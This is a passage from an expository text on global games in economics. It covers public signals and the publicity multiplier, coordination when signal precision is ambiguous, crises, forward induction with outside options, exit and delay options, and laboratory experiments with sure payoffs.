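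Morris and Shin also give a condition for nonlinear payoffs. The equilibrium is unique if η²/ξ is below 2π(ε/K)², where K is the maximum sensitivity of the gain from taking the risk to the share of others who take it, and ε is the minimum sensitivity of that gain to the state. The more players depend on each other, the more precise their private signals have to be. In the linear game, where ε and K are both 1, the condition requires ξ to be above 0.64 when η is 2, which is slightly stricter than necessary.

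### Why public news moves behavior so much

A public signal gives players information about the state and about what everyone else has heard. Suppose η = 2, ξ = 1 and s = 0.2, and public news raises y from 0.7 to 0.8. A player whose private signal is 0.2 lower then has the same estimate of the state as before, so the cutoff would fall by 0.2 if only the estimate mattered. In equilibrium it falls by 0.79, from 0.70 to −0.09, because each player also expects the others to be more willing to take the risky action. Morris and Shin call the ratio between the two effects the *publicity multiplier*. It grows without limit as ξ falls towards the critical precision.

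Public news has little effect when private signals are very accurate. If ξ is 100, the same news lowers the cutoff by only 0.008. The change in the players' estimates accounts for 0.002 of that, so most of the effect still comes from what players expect of each other.

Public information can also matter when players give it almost no weight in estimating the state. Suppose s = 0.2 and y = 0.6, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The prior then gets only 1/26 of the weight in players' estimates. Yet a player should take the risk only if the estimate is above about 0.83, compared with 0.7 without the prior, because a player at this cutoff expects only 37 percent of the others to join. If both sources become more accurate and the variance of the private errors stays four times the square of the prior variance, the cutoff approaches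 0.82 even though the weight of the prior in the estimates approaches zero.

Morris and Shin suggest that this explains why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that only repeat what is widely known. They also mention the price of debt, where the standard model underestimates how often risky bonds default, especially the riskiest ones. Bad public news about such a bond makes lenders worry about the borrower, and even more about the other lenders.

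They also cite an indirect test by Michael Chwe, who studied the price of television advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer when the audience is very large, as for the Super Bowl. Chwe guessed in advance which products people buy partly because others do, such as computers and beer, and which they buy regardless, such as batteries. He found that advertisers of the first group were the ones who pay the premium.

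Laboratory evidence mostly supports the predicted role of public information. *Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020) studies a game in which players try to choose a number close to both an unknown quantity and the numbers they expect others to choose. Subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicts, except when private information was much more precise than public information.

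### Signals of unknown accuracy

So far, the players have known how accurate their signals are. Often people don't know this and have no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible levels of accuracy. Economists call this *ambiguity*. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments in 1961 showed that many people prefer bets with known odds to ambiguous ones.

Ui assumes that such players judge each action by its lowest expected payoff across all the levels of accuracy that might be correct. They then choose the action whose lowest expected payoff is higher. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, in 1989.

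In Ui's introductory example, many players decide whether to invest in a project. The state is good or bad with equal probability. The project succeeds if the state is good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and not investing pays 0. Without further information, everyone investing is an equilibrium, because each player then expects a payoff of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. Nobody investing is also an equilibrium.

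Now each player receives a private signal, G or B, that matches the state with probability p. The players know only that p is between ½ and 1.

1. A player who receives B considers the possibility that the signal is always right. The state is then certainly bad, and investing pays −1. So this player doesn't invest, whatever the others do.
2. A player who receives G knows that players with B won't invest. If the signals are worthless, half of the others have B, so at most half will invest and the project will fail. This player doesn't invest either.

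Nobody invests, whichever signal arrives, because players treat bad news as reliable and good news as unreliable.

Poor information alone would not have this effect, because for any known value of p there is an equilibrium in which at least some players invest. If p is at most two thirds, everyone can invest whatever their signal, because bad news is too unreliable to deter them. If p is higher, players with signal G can invest, because more than two thirds of the players will have G when the state is good.

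Players can all decline to invest even when they know roughly what p is. Suppose they know that it is between 0.6 and 0.7. For a player with bad news, the worst case is 0.7, where investing has an expected payoff of −0.1 even if all the others invest. For a player with good news, the worst case is 0.6, where too few others have good news to make the project succeed. Nobody invests, although investment would be possible if p were known to be 0.6 or known to be 0.7.

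### The highest cutoff prevails

The same thing happens in the linear game when players know only that the precision ξ lies in some range. If players knew the precision, each value in the range would give one or more equilibrium cutoffs. Ui proves that the highest of all these cutoffs is also the highest equilibrium cutoff under ambiguity.

To see why, call this highest value k and suppose the others use it as their cutoff. For a player with a signal of k, the risky action has an expected payoff of exactly s at one precision and at least s at all the others. Its lowest expected payoff is therefore s, the same as the safe action's, so k is an equilibrium cutoff. No higher cutoff can be an equilibrium, because a player with a signal at that cutoff would expect more than s from the risky action at every precision.

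If there is a single equilibrium at each precision, ambiguity therefore never shrinks the range of signals at which players choose the safe action. In the game in the table above, players who know only that ξ is between 1 and 10 use the cutoff for a precision of 1 (1.49) if y = 0.6, and the cutoff for a precision of 10 (0.65) if y = 0.8.

Compared with a known precision of 2, ambiguity and lower known precision can move the cutoff in opposite directions. When y is 0.8, lowering the known precision to 1 reduces the cutoff from 0.43 to −0.09, while ambiguity raises it to 0.65. When y is 0.6, both changes raise the cutoff from 0.97 to 1.49.

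When signals are poor, ambiguity about their precision can also leave a single equilibrium where there would be several if the precision were known. Suppose y = 0.6 and players know only that ξ is between 0.0001 and 0.1. If they knew ξ, there would be three equilibria at any value in this range. In the equilibrium with the most risk-taking at ξ = 0.1, players take the risky action unless their signal is below about −7.6. But a player with a signal of −7.6 who doesn't know ξ also considers the possibility that it is 0.0001. The signal would then be almost uninformative, so the player would estimate the state at 0.6 and expect slightly more than half of the others to join. The risky action would be worth about 0.13, less than the safe payoff of 0.2, so this player plays safe.

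This rules out the bold and middle equilibria, leaving only a cutoff of about 12,000. No player will realistically see a signal that large, since the signal errors have a standard deviation of at most 100. Ui proves that this happens whenever the safe action is ex-ante Laplacian and the lowest possible precision is low enough. In principle, another action still survives at some signals, but in practice everyone plays safe.

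### Why a constant payoff matters now

Players who maximize expected utility respond only to the difference between the two actions' payoffs. This is not true of players who judge each action by its worst case, because they may assume a different precision of information for each action. The safe action's constant payoff is the same at every precision, so uncertainty about precision can only make the other action less attractive.

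In the altered game from earlier, the risky action pays θ and the "safe" action pays 1.2 minus the share of the others who take the risk. For any known precision, this game's cutoff is the same as in the original game with s = 0.2. But if y = 0.6 and players know only that ξ is between 1 and 10, the cutoff is about 1.16 in the altered game and 1.49 in the original. The "safe" action in the altered game also has a worst case, in which many of the others take the risk, so a player at the cutoff judges it as if ξ were 10 and the risky action as if ξ were 1.

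The safe action's payoff doesn't always have to be constant. With a flat prior, a player at the cutoff holds the same uniform belief about the share of others choosing each action, however precise the information is. An action whose payoff depends on what the others do but not on the state is therefore worth the same to this player at every precision. In Ui's application to bank runs, a depositor's payoff from withdrawing early depends only on how many others withdraw, so ambiguity makes a run more likely, just as it would if that payoff were fixed.

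### An experiment with two creditors

Toshiji Kawagoe and Ui tested the theory in the laboratory with a two-player version of the debt game. Laskar (2012) describes their design in *Ambiguity and Coordination in a Global Game Model of Financial Crises*. Two creditors each decide whether to renew a loan. As before, a creditor who leaves gets collateral worth s, and one who stays gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The project always succeeds if θ is above 1 and always fails if θ is below 0. In between, it succeeds only if both stay.

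All values of θ in an interval that extends beyond 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each creditor's signal has an error drawn uniformly from −w to w. Under ambiguity, the creditors know only a range for the error's variance, which depends on w. Kawagoe and Ui's theoretical analysis covers values of s from 3/8 to 5/8, for which the cutoff lies between 0 and 1.

If the creditors know w, their cutoff depends on it as follows:

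- For s below ½, it is w(1 − 2√(1 − 2s)).
- For s above ½, it is 1 − w(1 − 2√(2s − 1)).

If s = 0.55, the cutoff is 0.96 when w is 0.1 and 0.89 when w is 0.3, so larger errors of known size make creditors slightly more willing to stay. If creditors know only that w is between 0.1 and 0.3, they use the higher cutoff, 0.96. If s = 0.45, the cutoffs are 0.04 and 0.11, and creditors facing the same ambiguity use 0.11, as they would if they knew w was 0.3. An experimenter can therefore distinguish ambiguity from ordinary noise by choosing collateral worth more than one half.

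Ui reports that the data support the theory but does not report how large the effect was. It should be small with widths like these, because ambiguity raises the cutoff by about 0.04 at either value of s, compared with a known w of 0.2.

Laskar objects to the assumption in this work that the two creditors' signals have the same unknown distribution. A creditor who doubts her own information has no reason to think it is flawed in the same way as the other creditor's. In Laskar's version, the size of the random error is known, but each signal may also have an unknown bias. The worst case for a creditor considering staying is that her own signal is too high and the other's is too low.

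This assumption can change the cutoff greatly. Suppose s = 0.3, w = 0.1 and the bias is between −0.05 and 0.05. Without any bias, the cutoff is about −0.03. If both signals have the same unknown bias, the cutoff rises by 0.05, to about 0.02. If each signal has its own unknown bias, then in the worst case a creditor at the cutoff expects the other's signal to be 0.1 lower than hers. The chance that the other stays then falls from one half to one eighth, which is less than the collateral is worth. Creditors therefore stay only if θ is likely to be above 1. The cutoff is about 1.00, so they abandon nearly every project that needs them both.

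Ui's general model also lets a player's own signal be more or less precise than the others' signals, and the main results still hold. Players who reason from the worst case therefore lean toward the safe action in both versions, but how strongly they do so depends on which errors they think they share.

### Currency crises and debt crises

Imprecise information can have the opposite effect on a crisis from ambiguous information when its precision is known. Iachan and Nenov (2015), in *Information quality and crises in regime-change games*, study when less accurate signals make a crisis more likely. They start with a flat prior, under which precision matters only if the payoffs depend on the state.

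When signals are less accurate, players consider extreme states more likely. A speculator who attacks a currency gains more if the economy is very weak, because the currency then falls further, but loses at most the cost of the attack if the economy is very strong. Less accurate signals therefore raise the expected gain from attacking and make a crisis more likely.

A depositor faces the opposite situation. If the bank survives, waiting pays more in better states, but if it fails, waiting pays nothing, however bad the state. Poorer information therefore encourages depositors to wait. In the simple debt model, where staying pays 1 or 0 and the collateral is fixed, the precision of information does not affect which firms fail.

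| | Safe or state-independent action | Less precise signals make a crisis | Signals of unknown precision make a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency attack | Not attacking | More likely | Less likely |
| Debt rollover | Leaving | Neither | More likely |
| Bank run | Withdrawing early | Less likely | More likely |

The results for unknown precision come from Ui. The results in the first two columns have different causes. With known precision, the effect depends on which payoff responds more to the state, while with ambiguity it depends on whether the safe action prevents the crisis or helps to cause it.

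Iachan and Nenov also study a richer debt model, in which the chance of repayment depends on the state whether or not the lender comes under pressure. Poorer information can then make a crisis more or less likely. When players also have public information, relying less on it and more on private information has a separate effect, which depends on the prior mean. If the prior is favorable, this shift makes a crisis more likely.

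Suppose that in the debt game the collateral is worth 0.3 and the creditors' signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. By Ui's formulas, firms weaker than 0.30 fail if the creditors know this standard deviation. If they think it could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, firms weaker than about 0.35 fail. More ambiguity raises this threshold further, but never above about 0.37.

With collateral worth 0.7, the threshold is 0.70 if creditors know the standard deviation of the noise in their signals. The threshold is about 0.77 if they think the standard deviation could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and it approaches 1 if they think their signals might be worthless. Firms whose creditors have good collateral are therefore the most exposed to doubts about whether the signals are informative.

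Ui applies the currency model to the crisis in Thailand in 1997. The central bank spent its foreign reserves defending the baht against attacks from November 1996, and hid the losses by selling dollars for future delivery, so speculators couldn't tell how strong the peg was. Ui suggests that if the losses had been public, more speculators would have attacked and the baht would have fallen well before it did in July 1997. The history fits the model but doesn't test it, because other things also affected the attacks. The central bank told commercial banks to stop lending to non-residents, which made attacks harder for foreign speculators, and the final run came from Thais.

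*Information quality and regime change* (Helland, Iachan and colleagues, 2021) tested the prediction for known imprecision in a laboratory experiment and found the opposite. With the payoffs used, less accurate signals should have made people bolder, but they made people more cautious.

In one experiment, 160 students played in groups of ten. In each decision, a student could take a sure 20 points or choose the risky action, which paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 0 and 100, and the higher it was, the fewer participants the risky action needed. Each student saw a signal of Y that was off by up to 10 points in one treatment and up to 20 in the other. In equilibrium, students should take the risk when their signal is above 41.4 with the smaller errors and 37.8 with the larger ones. In the first round, the average cutoffs were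 37.1 with the smaller errors and 42.8 with the larger ones.

The evidence that larger errors raised the cutoff is fairly weak (p = 0.08), but the gap between the treatments differed significantly from the prediction (p = 0.03). The cutoffs moved closer together over the eight rounds.

Helland and colleagues explain the result with limited reasoning. Some players assume that all the others take the risk, other players respond to those, and only an estimated 22 percent of the students reason all the way to equilibrium. Larger errors make it harder to rely on opponents taking the risk, so players who expect them to take it become more careful. The fitted model gives average cutoffs of 34.8 and 40.2, which differ in the right direction.

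The fit depends on several assumptions, including a fixed degree of risk aversion and a starting belief that everyone takes the risk. The estimated error rate is 94 percent, so nearly every choice comes from the random part of the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the equilibrium prediction than for this explanation of why it fails.

### Objections to judging by the worst case

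Worst-case reasoning gives full weight to possibilities that a player may hardly believe in. In the linear game with y = 0.6, the cutoff is 1.49 if the lowest precision players consider is 1, and about 2.57 if it is 0.6. One barely credible possibility at the edge of the range can change behavior a great deal. The range itself is also hard to specify. Laskar notes that it reflects both the information people have and how much they dislike ambiguity, so an observer can't infer it from the facts alone.

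In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule, which averages over all the possible precisions and gives extra weight to the bad ones. The extra weight depends on a coefficient of ambiguity aversion, and the worst-case rule is the limit as this coefficient goes to infinity. Ui expects the less extreme rule to produce the same effects, only weaker, and leaves the full analysis for later work.

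Worst-case players can also go back on their own plans. In the earlier project that needs more than two thirds of the players, suppose p is between 0.6 and 0.7 and all the others will invest. Before the signals arrive, a player who plans to invest whatever the news expects 0.5, regardless of p. A player who plans to invest only after good news expects between 0.4 and 0.55, depending on p. The first plan is better in the worst case, by 0.5 to 0.4. But a player who chooses it and then receives bad news refuses to invest, because the worst-case expected payoff from investing is now −0.1.

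The reversal happens because players update their beliefs separately for each possible p and then look for the worst case again, and the worst p after bad news differs from the worst p before it. If the players could commit before the signals arrived, or never received any signals, everyone investing would be an equilibrium. Part of the safe action's advantage in this example therefore comes from the updating rule, not only from the players' dislike of ambiguity.

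People who dislike ambiguity may prefer to choose at random, since mixing two actions can hedge against the worst case of each. Ui's equilibria normally exclude such mixing, but they remain valid when one action is safe, because mixing with a constant payoff provides no hedge.

The results also require the risky action's payoff to rise as more of the other players take it, and the other action's payoff not to rise. A safe action meets its part of this requirement automatically because its payoff is constant. In games without a safe action, the requirement can fail even when the difference between the payoffs behaves as the standard theory requires. Ui's main results don't cover games where it fails.

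## Sure payoffs before play, and options to leave, wait or move

In the games covered so far, a better outside option has usually made players more cautious, because they could still take it when they chose their actions. If a player has to give up the option before the game starts, a better one can have the opposite effect, because refusing it shows what the player intends to do. Options to leave, wait or move elsewhere during the game can help or hurt coordination, and their value to each player depends on how the others use theirs.

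### Refusing a sure payoff

Suppose Ann and Bob face the stag hunt with payoffs 10, 0 and 6, but Ann can first take a sure 8 and leave. Bob sees whether she takes it. If she refuses, both choose stag or hare at the same time.

1. If Ann refuses the 8 and then hunts hare, she gets 6. She could have had 8, so this plan is strictly dominated.
2. When Bob sees that Ann has refused, he can therefore expect her to hunt stag. He gets 10 from joining her and 6 from hunting hare, so he hunts stag.
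3. Ann can work this out. She expects 10 from refusing, so she refuses, and they catch the stag.

A sure payoff of 4 would have no such effect. Ann would refuse it whichever animal she planned to hunt, since hare alone gives her 6, so Bob would learn nothing. The argument works only if the sure payoff is between 6 and 10.

If a hare were worth 8, Ann and Bob would each need to be 80 percent sure that the other would hunt stag before doing so themselves. But if hares are worth less and Ann can choose a sure payoff of 8 instead of playing, that option leads them both to hunt stag.

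Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*, because players use earlier choices to predict later ones. Elon Kohlberg proposed it in 1981, according to *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016). His example was a battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, the other gives Ann 1 and Bob 3, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. If Ann turns down a sure 2 to play this game, she must be aiming for her 3, so Bob should accept 1.

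### The argument from risk dominance

One can also solve the game backwards, starting with the stag hunt. Hare is risk dominant there, so someone who relies on risk dominance expects both players to hunt hare and get 6. Ann should then take the 8. This is also an equilibrium, because Ann does better by not playing if Bob would hunt hare.

Backward induction of this kind treats the stag hunt the same way whatever happened before it. Harsanyi and Selten made this a general requirement, called *subgame consistency*, that identical games should have identical solutions wherever they occur. Their theory would still choose stag in this stag hunt, because they gave payoff dominance priority. The objection therefore applies only if risk dominance is the better guide, as the global games results suggest.

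Forward induction also requires Bob to treat Ann's refusal as deliberate. If he thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that she refused by mistake and will hunt hare, he should hunt hare himself. Ann has to allow for this, and if she thinks Bob will hunt stag with probability 0.7, she expects only 7 from playing and should take the sure 8. A sure payoff of 6.5 would support the same inference, but she would need to be only 65 percent sure that Bob will hunt stag to refuse it.

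### Tests with a sure payoff

Cooper, De Jong and colleagues (1992), in *Forward induction in coordination games*, tested a stag hunt in which one player had an outside option. According to Blume and colleagues, most pairs reached the efficient equilibrium when that player refused an option large enough to matter. Players who refuse may just be more confident, but the efficient outcome also depends on their partners, who had not selected themselves in this way.

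Blume and colleagues ran a related test in which each player could pay to send a message naming an action before play. In their stag hunt, each player gets 1,000 if both take the risk, a player who takes it alone gets 0, and the safe action pays 800.

Suppose a message costs 50 and both players expect to stay silent and play safe. A player who sends a message and then plays safe gets 750, less than the 800 from staying silent and playing safe, so anyone who sends one must intend to take the risk. The other player should then take the risk too, which gives the sender 950, so the safe outcome is unstable. If both players instead expect to send messages and take the risk, each gets 950. A player who stays silent can beat 950 only by taking the risk, so silence signals the same intention at no cost, and this outcome is unstable too. The only surviving outcome with predictable choices is for both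 to stay silent and take the risk.

This was the most common behavior in the experiment from the start. When messages had a small cost, players sent far fewer of them but coordinated efficiently about as often as when messages were free. When a message cost more than 200, too much for any player to recover, players mostly ended up in the safe equilibrium, so the option to pay for a message helped only when someone could have had a reason to use it.

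The evidence from the battle of the sexes is weaker. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player take a certain payoff instead of playing. The option changed behavior, but they found only limited support for forward induction. They attribute part of the effect to a *focal point*, an outcome that players expect because it stands out. Offering the option to only one player may draw attention to that player's favorite outcome.

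Shahriar (2011), in *The Power of an Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point*, notes that experiments have found this effect even when the option is worth less to the player than either equilibrium. The sure 4 in the stag hunt is such an option, so refusing it reveals nothing. An outcome that looks like forward induction therefore doesn't show that players reasoned that way.

Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, designed a game in which forward and backward induction give different answers. Two players simultaneously chose how to divide 12 points, either 6 each or 9 for player 1 and 3 for player 2. If their choices differed, both got nothing. In half of the games, on average, player 1 could first choose to take 7 points instead of playing, which gave player 2 4 points.

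Forward induction predicts that player 1 refuses the 7, since player 1 would do so only to get 9, and that player 2 then accepts 3. Risk dominance predicts the equal split, because the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from switching alone, and 6 × 6 is more than 9 × 3. Player 1 should then take the 7, since the equal split gives player 1 less.

In 1989 and 1990, 154 students in Bonn played this game in 13 sessions of 50 rounds, with new random partners each round. Player 1 took the sure payoff 88 percent of the time. Fewer than 2 percent of the games with the option ended in the outcome that forward induction predicts.

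| Result of the division game | No sure payoff on offer | Player 1 refused the sure payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 86% | 38% |
| Unequal split | 1% | 13% |
| No agreement | 14% | 49% |

Refusing did change what players expected. Player 1 proposed the unequal split in 57 percent of games after refusing, compared with 11 percent when there was nothing to refuse. For player 2, the figures were 18 and 4 percent. This contradicts subgame consistency, but player 2 proposed the unequal split far too rarely to make refusing worthwhile. After refusing, player 1 could expect about 1.6 points from proposing the unequal split, which had an 18 percent chance of agreement, and about 4.9 from proposing the equal split. Player 1 would have needed a 78 percent chance of getting the 9 to match the sure 7.

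The result is evidence against forward induction where it requires one player to accept a bad deal. Balkenborg and Nagel note that in other experiments many people give up money to avoid a very unequal split. If more than two in nine of the people in the role of player 2 would do this, aiming for the 9 pays less than 7 on average, even if all the others give way. Refusing a sure 8 in the stag hunt doesn't require anyone to accept a bad deal, because both hunters get 10.

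Alternatively, player 1 may have thought player 2 equally likely to choose either action, which would make the 9 worth 4.5 on average. But the same belief would lead player 1 to take the outside option in a battle of the sexes, where other experimenters have seen forward induction succeed.

If players pay a fee of 7 to play a stag hunt, two hare hunters each lose 1 and two stag hunters each gain 3. Players who choose to pay the fee reveal that they intend to hunt stag. A compulsory fee reveals nothing about their intentions, and because it lowers every payoff equally, it shouldn't change what they do. Yet Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, found that a fee that turned the usual outcome into a loss improved coordination even when players had to pay it. Players seem to expect one another to avoid outcomes in which they lose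 money, and this simpler cause may explain some apparent successes of forward induction.

### A partnership that either side can leave

People who work together repeatedly can usually leave, and what they give up by leaving depends on how long they expect the partnership to last. Chassang studies two partners who each decide every period whether to stay. If either leaves, the partnership ends for good and both take up their outside options. The return from working together varies from period to period, and each partner has a slightly inaccurate private signal of it.

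Suppose working together is almost always worth 1 per period more than the outside option, and occasionally much more or much less. Each partner values next period's payoffs at 0.9 times this period's, so a lasting partnership is worth about 10 more than separating. A partner who stays while the other leaves loses C, for a net payoff of 1 − C. A partner who leaves gets no extra gain.

If both partners know the return exactly, staying is an equilibrium however large C is. Each expects about 10 from staying and 0 from leaving, and C doesn't affect the choice because neither expects to stay alone.

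With private signals, the decision in each period is a global game whose payoffs include the value of future play. When signals are very accurate, partners choose the risk-dominant action, which is best if the other partner is equally likely to stay or leave.

- Partners who expect to stay together in future compare ½ × 10 + ½ × (1 − C) with 0. They stay if C is below 11.
- Partners who expect to separate next period compare ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − C) with 0. They stay if C is below 2.

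If C is below 2, the partnership lasts, and if C is above 11, it breaks up. Between 2 and 11, whichever outcome the players expect occurs. Private signals therefore leave only one outcome in each period for given expectations about the future, but they don't determine those expectations. Chassang (2010), in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, contrasts this with one-shot games, where private signals select a single equilibrium.

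When signals are very accurate, a partner almost never stays alone, but the loss from staying alone still determines whether the partnership can last. A test that assumes the partners will choose the best equilibrium under full information would miss this effect.

If the outside option improves so that working together is worth only 0.5 more per period, every term in the calculation except C halves, and the partnership can last only if C is below 5.5.

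### Moving to another project

The partners' outside option was a fixed amount. In Steiner's *Coordination of Mobile Labor* (2006), people's alternative to one joint project is to join another, so the value of their outside option depends on how well the other projects do.

In his model, many industries each start with the same number of workers. An industry of quality θ succeeds at once if at least a share 1 − θ of its workers stay. Each worker has a private signal of θ for their own industry and decides whether to stay or move to another, randomly chosen industry. Workers who stay get 1 if their industry succeeds at once and 1 − c if it succeeds only after newcomers arrive, where c is the cost of delay. Those who move also get 1 − c if their new industry succeeds. Everyone in an industry that fails gets 0.

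Suppose signals are very accurate and almost every industry has θ close to 0.3, so it needs about 70 percent of its workers to stay. If all workers stayed, every industry would succeed and everyone would get a payoff of 1. Let p be the share of industries that fail, which is also the share of all workers who move.

1. A worker at the cutoff thinks every share of colleagues is equally likely to stay. The chance that enough stay at once is 0.3. With newcomers, it rises to 0.3 + p.
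2. Staying is therefore worth 0.3c + (1 − c)(0.3 + p), or 0.3 + (1 − c)p.
3. Moving is worth (1 − c)(1 − p).
4. Setting the two equal gives p = ½ − 0.3/(2(1 − c)), as long as this is positive.

| Cost of moving or delay (c) | Industries that fail | Value of moving | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

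*Results when θ is close to 0.3 in every industry*

When moving costs little, workers have a good alternative and give up on industries that could have succeeded. Raising the cost to 0.7 makes everyone stay, so nobody pays it. A small increase from zero does harm because many workers still move and now pay the cost.

Better opportunities elsewhere can have the same effect. If θ rises in every industry, moving also becomes more attractive, so the number of failing industries falls only gradually. By contrast, an isolated industry with a fixed outside option of 0.5 would switch from failure to success as θ rose past 0.5. Steiner also finds that a larger payoff from success can lower welfare because it tempts more people to leave for another industry.

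The cost c can stand for the time it takes to retrain. Steiner warns against reading the result as a case for restricting movement, because the result depends on the parameter values. When θ is close to 0.8, for instance, no industry fails if c is at least 0.2, and raising c further has no effect. With only two industries, there can be several equilibria, including one in which workers rarely leave one industry and often leave the other, although the two were alike at the start.

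*Coordination Cycles* (Steiner 2006), a companion paper, studies players who face a series of coordination problems and can invest or wait in each. Their fear of going bankrupt and losing later profits can produce cycles.

### Leaving or joining halfway through a project

Being able to reverse a decision can only help someone who decides alone, but in a coordination game the other players can reverse theirs too. Kováč and Steiner (2008), in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, ask when reversibility makes people more willing to start a two-stage project. With an *exit option*, players who join at the start can leave before the second stage. With a *delay option*, players who stay out at the start can join for the second stage. Players receive a new private signal between the stages.

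Their main result extends the uniform belief to these games. A player at the entry cutoff values the second stage as if leaving were impossible and every share of participants in that stage were equally likely. The player can leave and holds a more complicated belief, but the effects of these two differences on the value cancel out.

Whether the option matters then depends on how the stages are linked. A project has *forward spillovers* if more participants in the first stage raise profits in the second, and *backward spillovers* if more participants in the second stage raise profits in the first. If there are no spillovers of either kind and signals are very accurate, neither option changes the entry cutoff.

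Suppose, for example, that in each stage staying out gives a payoff of s and taking part gives θ + l − 1, where l is the share of players taking part in that stage. Let d = 1 + s − θ, the share at which the two choices give the same payoff. Without an option to reverse, players enter when d is below ½, that is, when θ is above s + ½. Now suppose that players can exit and that there are forward spillovers, so second-stage profits depend on the average of l over both stages. Suppose also that signals are very accurate and the second is much more accurate than the first, so that players effectively learn how many others entered.

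1. A player at the entry cutoff expects half of the others to enter, so the first stage adds ½ − d on average.
2. After the first stage, entrants stay if the share who entered is above some level a. If it is exactly a, an entrant thinks every share from 0 to a is equally likely to stay, so the average over the two stages is expected to be ¾a. The entrant is indifferent when this equals d, so a = 4d/3.
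3. If a share l above a entered, they all stay, and each gains l − d in the second stage. Averaged over all possible values of l, counting zero when the player leaves, this adds (1 − a²)/2 − d(1 − a).
4. The two stages together add zero when 1 − 2d + 4d²/9 = 0, so d is about 0.573 and the cutoff is s + 0.427.

The same method gives the other cutoffs.

| Project | Neither option | Exit option | Delay option |
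|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | s + 0.50 | s + 0.50 | s + 0.50 |
| Forward spillovers | s + 0.50 | s + 0.43 | s + 0.57 |
| Backward spillovers | s + 0.50 | s + 0.59 | s + 0.41 |

An exit option protects a player from a failing second stage, but it also lets others leave. With forward spillovers, those who leave have already contributed to the second stage, so the protection matters more. With backward spillovers, their leaving also reduces what everyone earned in the first stage. The delay option has the opposite effects, because players who join late miss the chance to contribute early.

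These options can matter even if people rarely use them. In the examples with an exit option, nearly everyone who enters stays to the end unless θ is very close to the cutoff. But an exit option can attract people to projects they then abandon. Kováč and Steiner show that, with very accurate signals, all players complete a project they have started only if the second stage is worthwhile for someone who knows that everybody entered and thinks the share who will stay is equally likely to be anything from zero to one.

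### Waiting to see who joins

In Kováč and Steiner's model, players learn between the stages even if nobody acts. Often, though, players can learn only by watching others go first. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies players who can join a task at once or wait, see how many have joined, and then decide. The payoff from joining is l − θ, where l is the share who have joined by the end and θ is now the difficulty of the task, so players join when their signals are *low*. Late joiners get this payoff multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

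In a very large group, the share who join at once reveals θ exactly to those who waited. Park and colleagues assume that those players then coordinate on the better equilibrium, so they all join if θ is at most 1. Joining early therefore gains (1 − γ)(1 − θ) over waiting if the task is feasible. If it isn't, early joiners are stuck with a loss.

The difficulty θ has a standard normal distribution, and each signal adds an error with variance σ². Park and colleagues prove that there is a unique cutoff for joining early if σ² is below 2π, which means a standard deviation below about 2.5. The cutoff falls as γ rises, because players lose less by waiting and so fewer join early.

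For σ = 0.5, solving their equation gives the following results.

| | Cutoff for joining at once | Share who join at once if θ = 0.7 | Average payoff if θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second chance | 0.73 | 53% | −0.09 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.91 | 66% | 0.22 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.78 | 56% | 0.23 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.55 | 38% | 0.26 |

When players have only one chance to join, about half of them attempt a task that needs 70 percent, and they lose. If the rest get a second chance, they follow and the task succeeds. When γ is low, more players join immediately than if waiting were impossible, because they expect the others to follow.

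The option to wait raises average payoffs at any level of noise if γ is low enough, and at any γ if the signals are accurate enough. It can lower them when signals are poor and players lose little by waiting. Players then put off even easy tasks that most of them would otherwise have joined at once, and they lose more from the delay than they gain from better coordination.

These gains depend on the assumption about late joiners. When γ is 0.8 and θ is 0.7, only 38 percent have joined by the second stage, so a player who expects nobody else to join should stay out. It is then an equilibrium again for all the remaining players to join, and also for all of them to stay out. If they all stayed out, those who had joined early would each lose 0.32.

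In *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan find a related problem when players can attack a regime over many periods and learn as they go. There may be several equilibria even if the same information would leave only one in a single round. Kováč and Steiner avoid this by assuming that what players learn between stages is private.

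## What people choose in experiments with a sure payoff

The cutoffs so far assume that players hold the beliefs the theory prescribes. Experimenters test these cutoffs by offering people a choice between a sure amount of money and a larger amount that they get only if enough others choose it too. The cutoffs people use mostly move in the direction the theory predicts, but people often take the risk when it predicts they won't.

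### Pricing a coordination game

The €15 prize in the earlier calculations comes from an experiment that Heinemann and colleagues ran in 2003. In it, 174 people, mostly business and economics students, made their choices at computers, 146 in Frankfurt and 28 in Barcelona. Another 86 people made the same choices on paper, for smaller stakes, at a Cologne meeting of Mensa, the high-IQ society.

Each participant belonged to an anonymous group of 4, 7 or 10 and made 40 choices between a sure payoff and an alternative, in four blocks of ten. Within a block, the sure payoff rose from €1.50 to €15 in steps of €1.50. In three of the blocks, the alternative paid €15 if at least K of the N group members chose it, and nothing otherwise. K was set so that a participant needed one third, two thirds or all of the others to join. In the fourth block, the alternative was a lottery that paid €15 with a known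 probability of two thirds. Participants learned nothing about the others' choices until the end, when the computer picked one of the 40 choices and paid each person for it.

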